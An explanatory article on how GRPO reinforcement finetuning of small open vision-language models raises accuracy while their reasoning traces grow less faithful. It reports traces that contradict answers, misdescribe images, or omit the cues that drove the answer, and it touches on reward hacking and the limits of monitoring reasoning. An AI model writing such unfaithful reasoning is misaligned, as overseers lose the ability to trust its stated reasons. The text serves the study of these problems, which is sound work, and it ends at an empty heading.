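# How reinforcement finetuning affects accuracy and chain-of-thought faithfulness in vision-language models

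## How vision-language models are trained to reason by reinforcement

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Since early 2025, several research groups have trained VLMs to write out their reasoning before they answer a question about an image. The usual method is reinforcement finetuning, in which the model produces several responses to the same question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This usually raises accuracy on test questions, but the written reasoning, or trace, can get worse at the same time.

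The faithfulness of a reasoning trace covers whether it agrees with the model's answer, whether it describes the image correctly, and whether it influences the answer at all. In an example from *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), the paper's finetuned model correctly answers "box" to a question about a picture, but its trace leads to "lamp", and only 33% of what the trace states about the picture is accurate. A test that scores only answers would mark this response correct. *Faithful GRPO* and *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) both found that such mismatches became more common as training raised accuracy.

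### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers called a vector. To use a picture, a VLM has to turn it into vectors of the same kind. Most of the experiments on faithfulness use Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model converts pictures into vectors.

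The software first resizes the picture so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder then cuts it into 14-by-14-pixel patches and computes a vector for each one. The encoder is a transformer, the same type of neural network as the language model. In 28 of its 32 layers, each patch exchanges information only with patches in the same 112-by-112-pixel window; in the other four, it exchanges information with every patch. A small network then joins each set of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). Each visual token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 400 tokens.

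The language model receives these visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and generates its response one token at a time. Each new token depends on the picture, the question, and the response so far.

Alibaba's team started the language half of the model from the weights of Qwen2.5, an existing text-only model, and trained the vision encoder from scratch before training the parts together. Reinforcement finetuning does not have to update both halves. Kancheti and colleagues froze the vision encoder throughout, so any change in how their model used a picture came from the parts that process the encoder's output.

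### Trace and answer

The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning inside "think" tags and its final answer inside "answer" tags, so that a program can extract the answer and compare it with the known correct one without having to interpret the rest. VLM researchers took the reasoning tags, and much of the training recipe, from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about a text-only model.

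Kancheti and colleagues write a response as $o = (s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_T, a)$, where each $s_t$ is a reasoning step and $a$ is the final answer. The model generates the response as one continuous sequence, and when it generates $a$, it can use the question and visual tokens directly, as well as the reasoning steps. The architecture therefore does not require the answer to follow from the steps, although people tend to read the response as an argument with a conclusion. If the steps and answer agree, it is because training made agreement likely.

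### One training step

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The older method, PPO, also trains a second network, typically about the same size as the model, to estimate how well a response is likely to score. Training uses that estimate as a baseline and rewards responses that score above it. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

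A training step begins with a prompt $x$, here an image and a question. The model samples $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, $o_1, \ldots, o_G$. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question; the VLM studies make do with far fewer, 5 for Kancheti and colleagues and 8 for Zhao and colleagues. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. The advantage of a rollout is its reward measured against the rest of its group:

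$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rarer a correct answer is within its group, the larger its advantage.

If all the rollouts earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the advantage-driven part of the update. Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong are therefore nearly useless for training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a study of text-only models, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Before training, Kancheti and colleagues had the model try each question four times and mostly kept those it got right on some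 tries and wrong on others.

The update then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

The outer sum runs over the rollouts in the group and the inner one over the tokens of a rollout. Each token contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

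$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid x,\, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over prompts and sampled groups.
- $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything in the rollout before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the probability it gave when it sampled the rollout, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the ratio of the two.
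- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy of the model, usually the starting model; $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs.

The clip limits how far a batch of rollouts can change the model. Kancheti and colleagues list a clip ratio of $\varepsilon = 0.28$. With this value, if a rollout has a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once a token is 1.28 times as probable as it was at sampling. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops growing once the token's probability falls to 0.72 times its value at sampling. Before the first update on a batch, the ratio of current to sampling probability is exactly 1, so the clip matters only when a run makes several updates on the same rollouts.

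The last term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each token it is computed as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. In DeepSeekMath $\beta$ was 0.04. Many later runs weaken the penalty or remove it. Kancheti and colleagues give 0.001 in their main text and 0.01 in their table of settings, and Zhao and colleagues set it to zero. Reasoning Curriculum and *AgentMath* (2025), another text-only study, drop it too, on the grounds that it discourages exploration. In the Apple runs, then, no term in the objective held the traces near the way the starting model wrote.

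The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ has an index for the rollout but none for the token, so training reinforces or discourages every token in the trace and the answer equally. DeepSeekMath also tested a finer version, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This version did better on the paper's mathematics tests, but it needs a model that can grade steps, and the standard VLM recipe scores only the finished response.

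### What the reward checks

DeepSeekMath used a trained model to produce the rewards. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1 replaced that model with fixed rules that gave two equally weighted rewards: one for a correct answer and one for using the tags correctly. The stated reason was to avoid reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds responses that a learned scorer rates highly even though they don't do the task well. Rewards based on comparison with a known answer, called verifiable rewards, are much harder to exploit. They work wherever the right answer is short and known in advance, as with counting objects or picking one of four options.

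Zhao and colleagues give a reward of 0 to a response that ignores the required format, 0.1 to one that puts its reasoning and answer in the proper tags, and 1 if the answer is also correct. Kancheti and colleagues give half a point for format and half for a correct answer, which they check by exact match against the correct option after removing punctuation.

The choice between these two scales makes little difference once a model uses the tags reliably. If every rollout in a group has the correct format and only some of the answers are right, the rewards are 0.1 and 1 under the Apple rule and 0.5 and 1 under the other. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into the same advantages, so only the correctness of the answer affects training. Reasoning Curriculum uses no format reward.

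The program checks that the reasoning tags are present, but neither rule uses the text inside them. The program does not use the image or check whether the statements in the tags are true of it, whether they lead to the model's answer, or whether the answer would have been different without them. Under the Apple rule, the lamp-and-box response gets the full reward of 1, the same as a response that describes the image correctly and concludes "box". Because all tokens in a response share one advantage, whenever another rollout in the group fails, the update makes the sentences about the lamp more likely along with the answer.

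### The warm start

Some groups use supervised training before reinforcement. In this warm start, the model learns to reproduce example traces token by token, so it already writes in the desired style when the first rollouts are sampled. The stage is optional. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement alone, but started reinforcement for its successor, R1, from a supervised checkpoint.

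VLM researchers have applied reinforcement both with and without a warm start, which is initial training on example reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues applied it directly to the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Kancheti and colleagues used a warm start of about 45,000 traces. To produce them, they had the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, generate a tree of reasoning paths for each of 6,000 questions, referring to regions of the image by coordinates. They kept short paths that ended in the correct answer. They also added some traces that follow a wrong branch, continue with a fixed phrase expressing second thoughts, and then switch to a right branch.

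Whether a warm start produces sound traces at the outset depends on how the examples were chosen. Here they were again chosen by whether the final answer matched the known one, so a trace could pass even if it contained a false statement about the picture. Other projects screen more carefully. For example, GPT models filtered the examples for VLAA-Thinker, a finetuned version of Qwen2.5-VL.

### The models behind the evidence

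Finetuning requires access to a model's weights, so the controlled training experiments use open models. Most of the evidence comes from three model families, usually in sizes from 2 to 8 billion parameters. Alibaba released Qwen2-VL in 2024 and its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, in February 2025. Qwen2.5-VL was pre-trained on more than three times as much data as Qwen2-VL and has versions with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. InternVL3, also from 2025, is a separate open family. Experiments use its 8-billion-parameter version mainly to check whether a result is specific to Alibaba's models.

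Besides running their own training, Zhao and colleagues tested five published reasoning models (SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial). All five are finetuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, so they share whatever strengths and weaknesses it had, though they differ in data, rewards and warm start. The Apple group repeated its tests of misleading text on InternVL3-8B and on SenseNova-SI, which is finetuned from InternVL3-8B for spatial questions, and found the same general pattern.

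All of these models are far smaller and older than the leading systems of late 2026. The Qwen2.5-VL report compares its largest version with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading systems in 2024, and most of the experiments use versions at most a tenth as large. The open families also have newer versions. The *Singpath-VL Technical Report* (2026) cites Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025. The results therefore apply most directly to small open models trained with the plain recipe above, and applying them to the largest systems requires separate evidence.

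## What faithfulness means here and how it is measured

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency, visual grounding, or causal dependence. Consistency means that the trace's conclusion matches the final answer. Visual grounding means that the trace's statements about the image are true. Causal dependence means that changing the trace or the image changes the answer. A response can have any one of these properties without the others, so measuring one reveals little about the other two.

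In an invented example, a photo shows an open laptop on a desk, with a red mug to its left and a plant to its right. The question is whether (A) the mug or (B) the plant is to the left of the laptop. The table gives four possible responses, and its last two columns show made-up results from two experiments. In the first, an experimenter rewrites the trace so that it argues for the other option. In the second, the model answers the same question about a mirror image of the photo.

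| | Trace | Answer | Consistent? | True visual statements | Answer changes with the trace? | Answer changes with the image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mug is left of the laptop. The plant is right of it. So it is the mug. | mug | yes | 2 of 2 | no | yes |
| 2 | The laptop is closed. A blue mug is on its left. So it is the mug. | mug | yes | 0 of 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | The mug is left of the laptop. The plant is right of it. So it is the mug. | plant | no | 2 of 2 | no | yes |
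| 4 | The plant is left of the laptop. The mug is right of it. So it is the plant. | mug | no | 0 of 2 | no | no |

Response 2 is consistent but misdescribes the image, in which the laptop is open and the mug is red. Response 1 reads best, but its trace did not influence the answer, which the model took directly from the picture. The answer in response 4 came from neither the trace nor the picture, and could have come from a habit of choosing the first option. A reward for the correct answer gives full marks to responses 1, 2 and 4. Response 3 earns only the points for format, even though its trace is identical to that of response 1.

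### Consistency

To measure consistency, researchers give the trace and the answer to a judge model, a separate model that does the scoring, and ask whether the two match. The judge does not need the image. If $c_i$ is 1 when the judge finds response $i$ consistent and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ responses

$$\text{inconsistency rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i .$$

The rate is 50% across the four invented responses but about 33% across the three with the correct answer, so it depends on which responses a study counts. Kancheti and colleagues report a rate of 24.5% in their abstract and 26.1% in their main text for a model trained with the plain GRPO recipe.

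Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a text-only model from Alibaba, as the judge, and printed its prompt in the *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They instructed the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct and to compare it with the last judgment in the trace, so earlier judgments can differ from the answer. If the answer is missing, the response counts as inconsistent. An empty trace counts as consistent, so a model that always answered without reasoning would get a perfect score.

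The supplement includes two examples. In one, the model reasons in its trace that a bus is closer to a traffic cone than a trailer is, and it answers "bus". The response is consistent even though the answer is wrong. In the other, the model concludes in its trace that a room has one curtain but picks the option for two, which is the correct answer, so the response is inconsistent.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used a different test. GPT-4.1 flagged any trace that contradicted the answer or suddenly reversed its own conclusion. A trace that reverses itself and then answers in line with its new conclusion passes the Apple test but fails this one, so rates from the two studies are not comparable.

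Zhao and colleagues checked their judge against two others, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On their five main benchmarks, all three judges gave the same verdict on 89.2% to 94.2% of responses. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. The kappa statistic corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge gave verdicts at random, at its usual rates. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more judges, ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, and from 0.80 to 0.84 on three more general benchmarks.

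The Apple group also compared the judge with people. Eight annotators labelled 600 responses from two of the published models, SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, with three annotators per response. A third of the responses came from ordinary prompts and the rest from prompts with a misleading start to the reasoning. All three annotators agreed on 554 of the 600. The judge then compared with the majority vote as follows:

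| | Judge: inconsistent | Judge: consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: inconsistent | 167 | 8 |
| Humans: consistent | 41 | 384 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 551 responses, or 91.8%. Given how often each side gave each verdict, chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, so kappa is (0.918 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or 0.81, which is high. The judge's errors were mostly false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 175 responses that people found inconsistent, but about one in five of its flags was wrong. It flagged 34.7% of responses as inconsistent, while the humans flagged 29.2%.

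A gap of a few percentage points between two models could therefore come from the judge. Trends within one training run are more reliable because the same judge scores every checkpoint, so a constant bias cancels out. But if training changes how a model writes, the judge's false alarms could change too, and the bias would not fully cancel. The human study covered finished models, so it cannot rule this out.

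### Visual grounding

A judge of visual grounding has to process the image as well as the text. Kancheti and colleagues split each trace into sentences and drop those that make no claim about the picture, such as plans and hedges. For each remaining sentence, a judge VLM receives the image, the question and the trace so far, and marks the sentence correct or incorrect. It checks whether the objects exist, whether they have the stated attributes, whether the spatial relations hold, and whether any box the trace draws contains what the trace says it does. If $v_k$ is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for an incorrect one, the grounding score of a trace with $K$ visual sentences is

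$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k .$$

In the invented example, $g$ is 1 for responses 1 and 3, and 0 for responses 2 and 4. Kancheti and colleagues' plainly trained model averaged 72.7%, so more than a quarter of its visual claims were wrong.

A high score doesn't mean that a trace contains the evidence the question calls for. For example, a trace whose only visual statement is "there is a desk" scores 100%. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) partly addresses this gap for traces that mix text with visual evidence, using a judge to score that evidence for relevance and sufficiency.

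Some models also write out the coordinates of the regions they refer to. If the dataset lists the correct regions, a program can check these without a judge. Kancheti and colleagues pair each of the $N$ predicted boxes with one of the $M$ correct boxes so as to get the best overall match, and compute

$$R_G = \frac{1}{\max(N, M)}\sum_{i} \mathrm{CIoU}(\hat b_i, b_{\sigma(i)}),$$

where $\hat b_i$ is a predicted box and $b_{\sigma(i)}$ its partner. CIoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, minus penalties if their centres lie apart or their proportions differ. Dividing by the larger of $N$ and $M$ lowers the score for missing boxes and for superfluous ones. The result shows whether the model pointed to the right place, but a trace can point to the right place and still describe it wrongly.

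The most detailed validation of a grounding judge comes from Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, a paper that Uppaal and colleagues published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. Their judge first writes a detailed description of the image. It then divides the trace into steps and labels each one as perception, which reads something off the image, or reasoning, which works with what earlier steps established. Only perception steps get a second label, faithful or unfaithful. The result is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

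$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{number of unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{number of perception steps}}$$

This rate pools the steps of the whole dataset, so longer traces count for more, whereas a mean grounding score gives every trace the same weight, however short. Suppose one trace makes a single visual claim, which is false, and another makes nine, all true. The mean grounding score is 50%, which could be misread as half the claims being false, but the UPR is 10%.

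For the human comparison, Uppaal and colleagues had ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer 300 questions from science, mathematics and general academic tests. Two of the paper's authors counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in each trace. The traces had 5.7 steps on average, of which the two annotators marked 0.6 as unfaithful. Uppaal and colleagues then computed an intraclass correlation between the judges' counts and the human ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and they treat values above 0.6 as acceptable.

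| Judge | Unfaithful steps | Perception steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Good judges identify almost the same perception steps as people do, but they are much less reliable at deciding whether those steps are true. Even the best judge's agreement with humans fell to 0.56 on the science questions. Asking it to describe the image first raised agreement slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69, while asking it to justify each label lowered agreement to 0.65. The comparison is also lenient because it uses the number of unfaithful steps in a trace, so a judge that flags the wrong step still agrees with the humans if the total is right. Grounding scores call for more caution than inconsistency rates because the judge can misperceive the same image the model did.

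With Claude 4 Sonnet as judge, better grounding did not consistently come with higher accuracy. ThinkLite-VL had its lowest UPR, 8.4%, on MMVP, which tests fine visual differences, but it answered only 35.0% of the questions correctly. On HallusionBench, which uses misleading images, its UPR was higher, at 22.0%, and so was its accuracy, at 55.3%. Among the four reasoning models tested on MMVP, all finetuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OpenVLThinker had both the highest accuracy and the highest UPR.

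Uppaal and colleagues then tried to repair the traces without training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for the first unfaithful step, and the model being tested rewrote it in up to three attempts, then continued its response from there. On MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's UPR fell from 8.4% to 1.7% and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. The detector and the judge are both Claude models, which could exaggerate the improvement, but with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as detector the UPR still fell to 2.1%. However, better descriptions of the image did not reliably produce better answers. ThinkLite-VL's accuracy dropped to 32.0% with the Qwen detector, and OpenVLThinker lost three points even with the Claude detector. MMVP has only 300 questions, so three points are nine answers.

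### What the text alone cannot establish

Judges who rate a trace as consistent are assessing only its text. In the invented example, any number of judges would correctly pass response 1, although its trace had no effect on the answer. The model can answer directly from the image and question, and Uppaal and colleagues point out that the trace may then be only a justification. Adding judges cannot settle whether the trace affected the answer, because the text can be the same in both cases.

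An inconsistent response is more informative than a consistent one. If the trace concludes "plant" and the answer is "mug", something other than that conclusion determined the answer. A high inconsistency rate is therefore evidence that answers often don't follow from the traces, but a low rate is not evidence that the traces produce the answers.

Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the match between trace and answer, and present their metric as a measure of that match, "rather than a complete test of internal mechanistic faithfulness". They contrast this with a stronger meaning from interpretability research, in which an explanation is faithful only if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Faithfulness in this stronger sense is hard to test directly. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language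 Models*, point out that these models have billions of parameters, that outsiders often cannot inspect them, and that their internal computation is not text. Researchers therefore usually test for influence from the outside, by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Causal dependence

The first experiments to check whether a model's chain of thought mentions a cue planted in the prompt used text-only models. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested biasing cues, such as worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models' chains of thought sounded plausible but left out or misrepresented the cue's influence. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) planted hints and found that models often used them to reach the right answer without mentioning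 them.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, intervened on the trace itself. In their early-answering test, the experimenter cuts the trace short and asks for the answer at once. Ley and colleagues illustrate it with the question of what 5! equals. If the model does not answer 120 after the first step, which only writes out the multiplication, but does after all the steps, then the steps probably guided the answer. Let $m(u)$ be the share of questions on which the model, given only the first fraction $u$ of its trace, already gives the answer it gives after the whole trace. The score is the area above that curve:

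$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(u)\,du$$

The area is zero if the model gives the same answers with no trace as with the full trace. Ley and colleagues adapted the test to single traces by replacing the share with the probability the model assigns to its final answer.

For a VLM, the experimenter can change the trace or the image. Write $a(I, q, t)$ for the answer to question $q$ about image $I$ after the model receives trace $t$, and $a(I, q)$ for the answer when it writes its own trace. With $t'$ an edited trace and $I'$ a different image, the two basic measures are

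$$D_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[a(I_i, q_i, t_i') \neq a(I_i, q_i, t_i)\big], \qquad D_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[a(I_i', q_i) \neq a(I_i, q_i)\big].$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the two answers to a question differ and 0 if they match. In the invented example, $D_{\text{trace}}$ is 25% and $D_{\text{image}}$ is 50%. The new image must change the correct answer, as the mirrored photo does; otherwise, an unchanged answer proves nothing. Studies report variants of these shares under names such as textual effect, visual effect and image sensitivity.

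A trained model's predictions can depend on the text in its reasoning trace but very little on the visual evidence. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tested reinforcement-finetuned models whose traces contain both. Editing the text changed the predictions significantly, while editing the visual evidence left them nearly unchanged.

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the method of planted cues to images, leaving the trace unedited. They took 100 two-option questions about which object is closer to the camera and made two versions of each, one with a cue pointing to the correct answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint printed on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects. The drop in accuracy from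 the first version to the second shows whether the cue influences the answer. For questions that the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, they used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the trace stated that the model relied on the cue, mentioned the cue but dismissed it, or did not mention it.

Models acknowledged using text cues more often than image cues, and almost never acknowledged using box thickness or left-right position. Acknowledgment also varied among cues that the authors had not planted. When models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, they often acknowledged using the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, none acknowledged using gender, although it affected their answers. The authors suggest that models mention the cues that sound like reasonable grounds for an answer, but do not have a theory of why.

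They also found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement (QVQ, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini) mentioned cues in their traces far more often than supervised or ordinary models, which almost never did. This is compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found, though the two results seem opposed, because the study compared different models rather than one model before and after training, and it measured whether traces mention a cue, not whether they are consistent or grounded. The reinforcement-trained group also consisted mostly of large commercial systems. The study classed VLM-R1, a small open model that its makers describe as R1-style, as supervised. For o4-mini, the researchers saw only a summary of the trace.

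Balasubramanian and colleagues chose planted cues because they doubt that editing a trace tests faithfulness reliably. An edited trace is text the model would not have written, so the model's response to it may not reflect its normal behaviour. The test also assumes that only the trace affects the answer, but a hidden factor may affect both. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which applies trace edits to medical VLMs, adds that a model may change its answer because it follows whatever text it receives, not because it reasons through its trace. Without controls for this, $D_{\text{trace}}$ will overstate how much the model relies on its own reasoning.

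An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how confident VLMs were in their final answer after each part of the trace. The models often committed to an answer in the first steps, and the rest of the trace reinforced it. The later steps may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, or the question may have been easy enough to settle early. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) argues that tests built on questions with a known right answer cannot separate question difficulty from faithfulness, and proposes a test designed to do so.

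Newer tests also detect effects too small to change the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) splits the response into two turns. The model first explains its answer, mentioning only the objects that matter for the decision, and then picks an option with the explanation still in its context. The experimenters compute the probability of each option in the second turn. If an intervention lowers the probability of "mug" from 95% to 60%, the model's answer is still "mug", so counting changed answers would miss the effect.

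## How accuracy and faithfulness change during training

To test whether reinforcement makes a model inconsistent, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and run the same test on each one. Testing only the finished model is not enough, because it may have been just as inconsistent before training or become inconsistent during its warm start. Three groups published checkpoint results in 2026. All of them trained Alibaba's Qwen models with GRPO, rewarded only the format and the correct answer, and found that inconsistency tended to grow during training.

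### The training runs

Zhao and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 32,000 spatial questions from the SAT2 dataset and 15,000 counting questions from Pixmo-Count. In a second run, they added 2,100 geometry problems to see whether these would make the model's reasoning more faithful in general, since correct answers in geometry often depend on explicit steps. In a third run, they used the same questions as in the second but inserted extra text, some of it misleading, into 40% of the spatial and counting prompts. Each run went through its data five times.

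Kancheti and colleagues trained their warm-started version of the same model for 1,000 steps on about 49,000 mostly spatial questions. Based on the batch sizes they list, the model sampled about 640,000 responses, roughly a third as many as in a full Apple run.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL and the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained each model in separate runs on spatial questions, mathematics problems and visual puzzles. In the puzzles, the model has to supply the missing number, colour, shape or size in a pattern. They took checkpoints from early, middle and late in each run and had them answer that run's training questions, which produced about 719,000 responses with a readable trace and answer.

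The three groups did not measure quite the same thing:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Kancheti and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions for checkpoints | five spatial benchmarks | seven spatial benchmarks | the training questions |
| Judge model | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 |
| Main measure | share of responses both correct and consistent | share of responses that are inconsistent | share of readable responses that are inconsistent |
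| Trace without a conclusion | consistent if the trace is empty | no clear rule | inconsistent |

The last row matters most for weak models, which often write traces that never reach a conclusion. Kancheti and colleagues' judge prompt has no clear rule for such traces because it tells the judge to mark vague reasoning as "uncertain" but allows only yes or no as an answer.

### Correct answers with contradictory traces

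Every response is either correct or wrong, and either consistent or inconsistent. Cao and colleagues give the full breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a test called PuzzleVQA, after it had trained on puzzles of the same kind:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.55% | 12.90% |
| Wrong | 20.95% | 3.60% |

Accuracy is the sum of the top row, about 75.5%. The inconsistency rate is the sum of the right-hand column, 16.5%. For each checkpoint, Zhao and colleagues plot accuracy as one curve and the top-left cell, the share of responses that are both correct and consistent, as another. If $A$ is accuracy and $J$ is the share that is both correct and consistent, then

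$$A - J = \text{share of responses that are correct but inconsistent.}$$

The gap between the two curves is therefore the top-right cell, 12.9% in this example. It leaves out wrong answers that contradict their traces.

With ordinary prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose over training, while the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their trace generally fell. This happened with and without the geometry problems. They published the results as curves without a table of values, and in the text they described the direction of the changes but not their size.

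Kancheti and colleagues report that over 1,000 steps, average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% and the inconsistency rate rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. They give the final inconsistency rate as 24.5% in their abstract, but either figure is more than triple the starting rate.

These figures alone do not show whether the share of responses that were both correct and consistent fell, as it did in the Apple runs, because most of the inconsistent responses could have been wrong. If correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be inconsistent, the share fell from about 53% to 48%. The puzzle results suggest this assumption is reasonable, since 17% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones were inconsistent.

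Inconsistency rose by 18.7 points, while accuracy rose by only 7.4. The model probably began to contradict its traces on some questions that it could already answer or still got wrong. If the new inconsistency came only from questions the model had learned to answer correctly, many other questions must have gone from right to wrong at the same time.

Cao and colleagues give an example of such a response. Their plainly trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It reasoned in its trace that the trailer was closer because it looked larger, but then correctly answered "traffic cone".

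They found that this example is typical, because the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion when the two disagreed. If that holds generally, a model that followed its traces more closely would sometimes lose accuracy. However, the group also counts a trace as inconsistent if it has no conclusion. Such a trace can't have a correct conclusion, so including these traces in the comparison would exaggerate the answer's advantage.

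### How much accuracy the training added

Most of the rise from 57.7% to 65.1% during reinforcement recovered accuracy that the model had lost earlier. Kancheti and colleagues found that, before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 64.2% on the same seven benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when asked to reason first. The warm start lowered the average to 57.7%, and reinforcement then raised it to 65.2% (as rounded in their results table), one point above the original model's direct answers.

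The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version followed much the same path. It scored 60.5% when answering directly, 57.3% when reasoning first, and 61.3% after training.

The larger trained model's one-point average gain over direct answering combines gains on four benchmarks with losses on three. Its biggest gain was 6.6 points on MindCube, which asks about scenes shown in several pictures, and its biggest loss was 4.3 points on OmniSpatial, another test of spatial reasoning. Overall, the untrained model was nearly as good for someone who only needs answers. In this run, reinforcement mostly taught the model to write a trace without losing accuracy, and by the end about a quarter of those traces contradicted the answer.

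Most of the accuracy gain still appeared only when the model could write its own reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues also tested their checkpoints with the reasoning suppressed, by filling the reasoning tags with a short fixed phrase so that the model went straight to its answer. Accuracy then improved only modestly over the untrained model and fluctuated during training.

If the trained models ignored their traces, removing the traces should have made little difference. Describing the picture in words may help a model answer, even when it draws the wrong conclusion from the description. Alternatively, the fixed phrase may hurt accuracy because it is unlike anything the model wrote during training. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

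Cao and colleagues show how inconsistency developed, but they do not list their models' accuracy before training, so we cannot tell from their results how much accuracy the models gained.

### Tasks and model size

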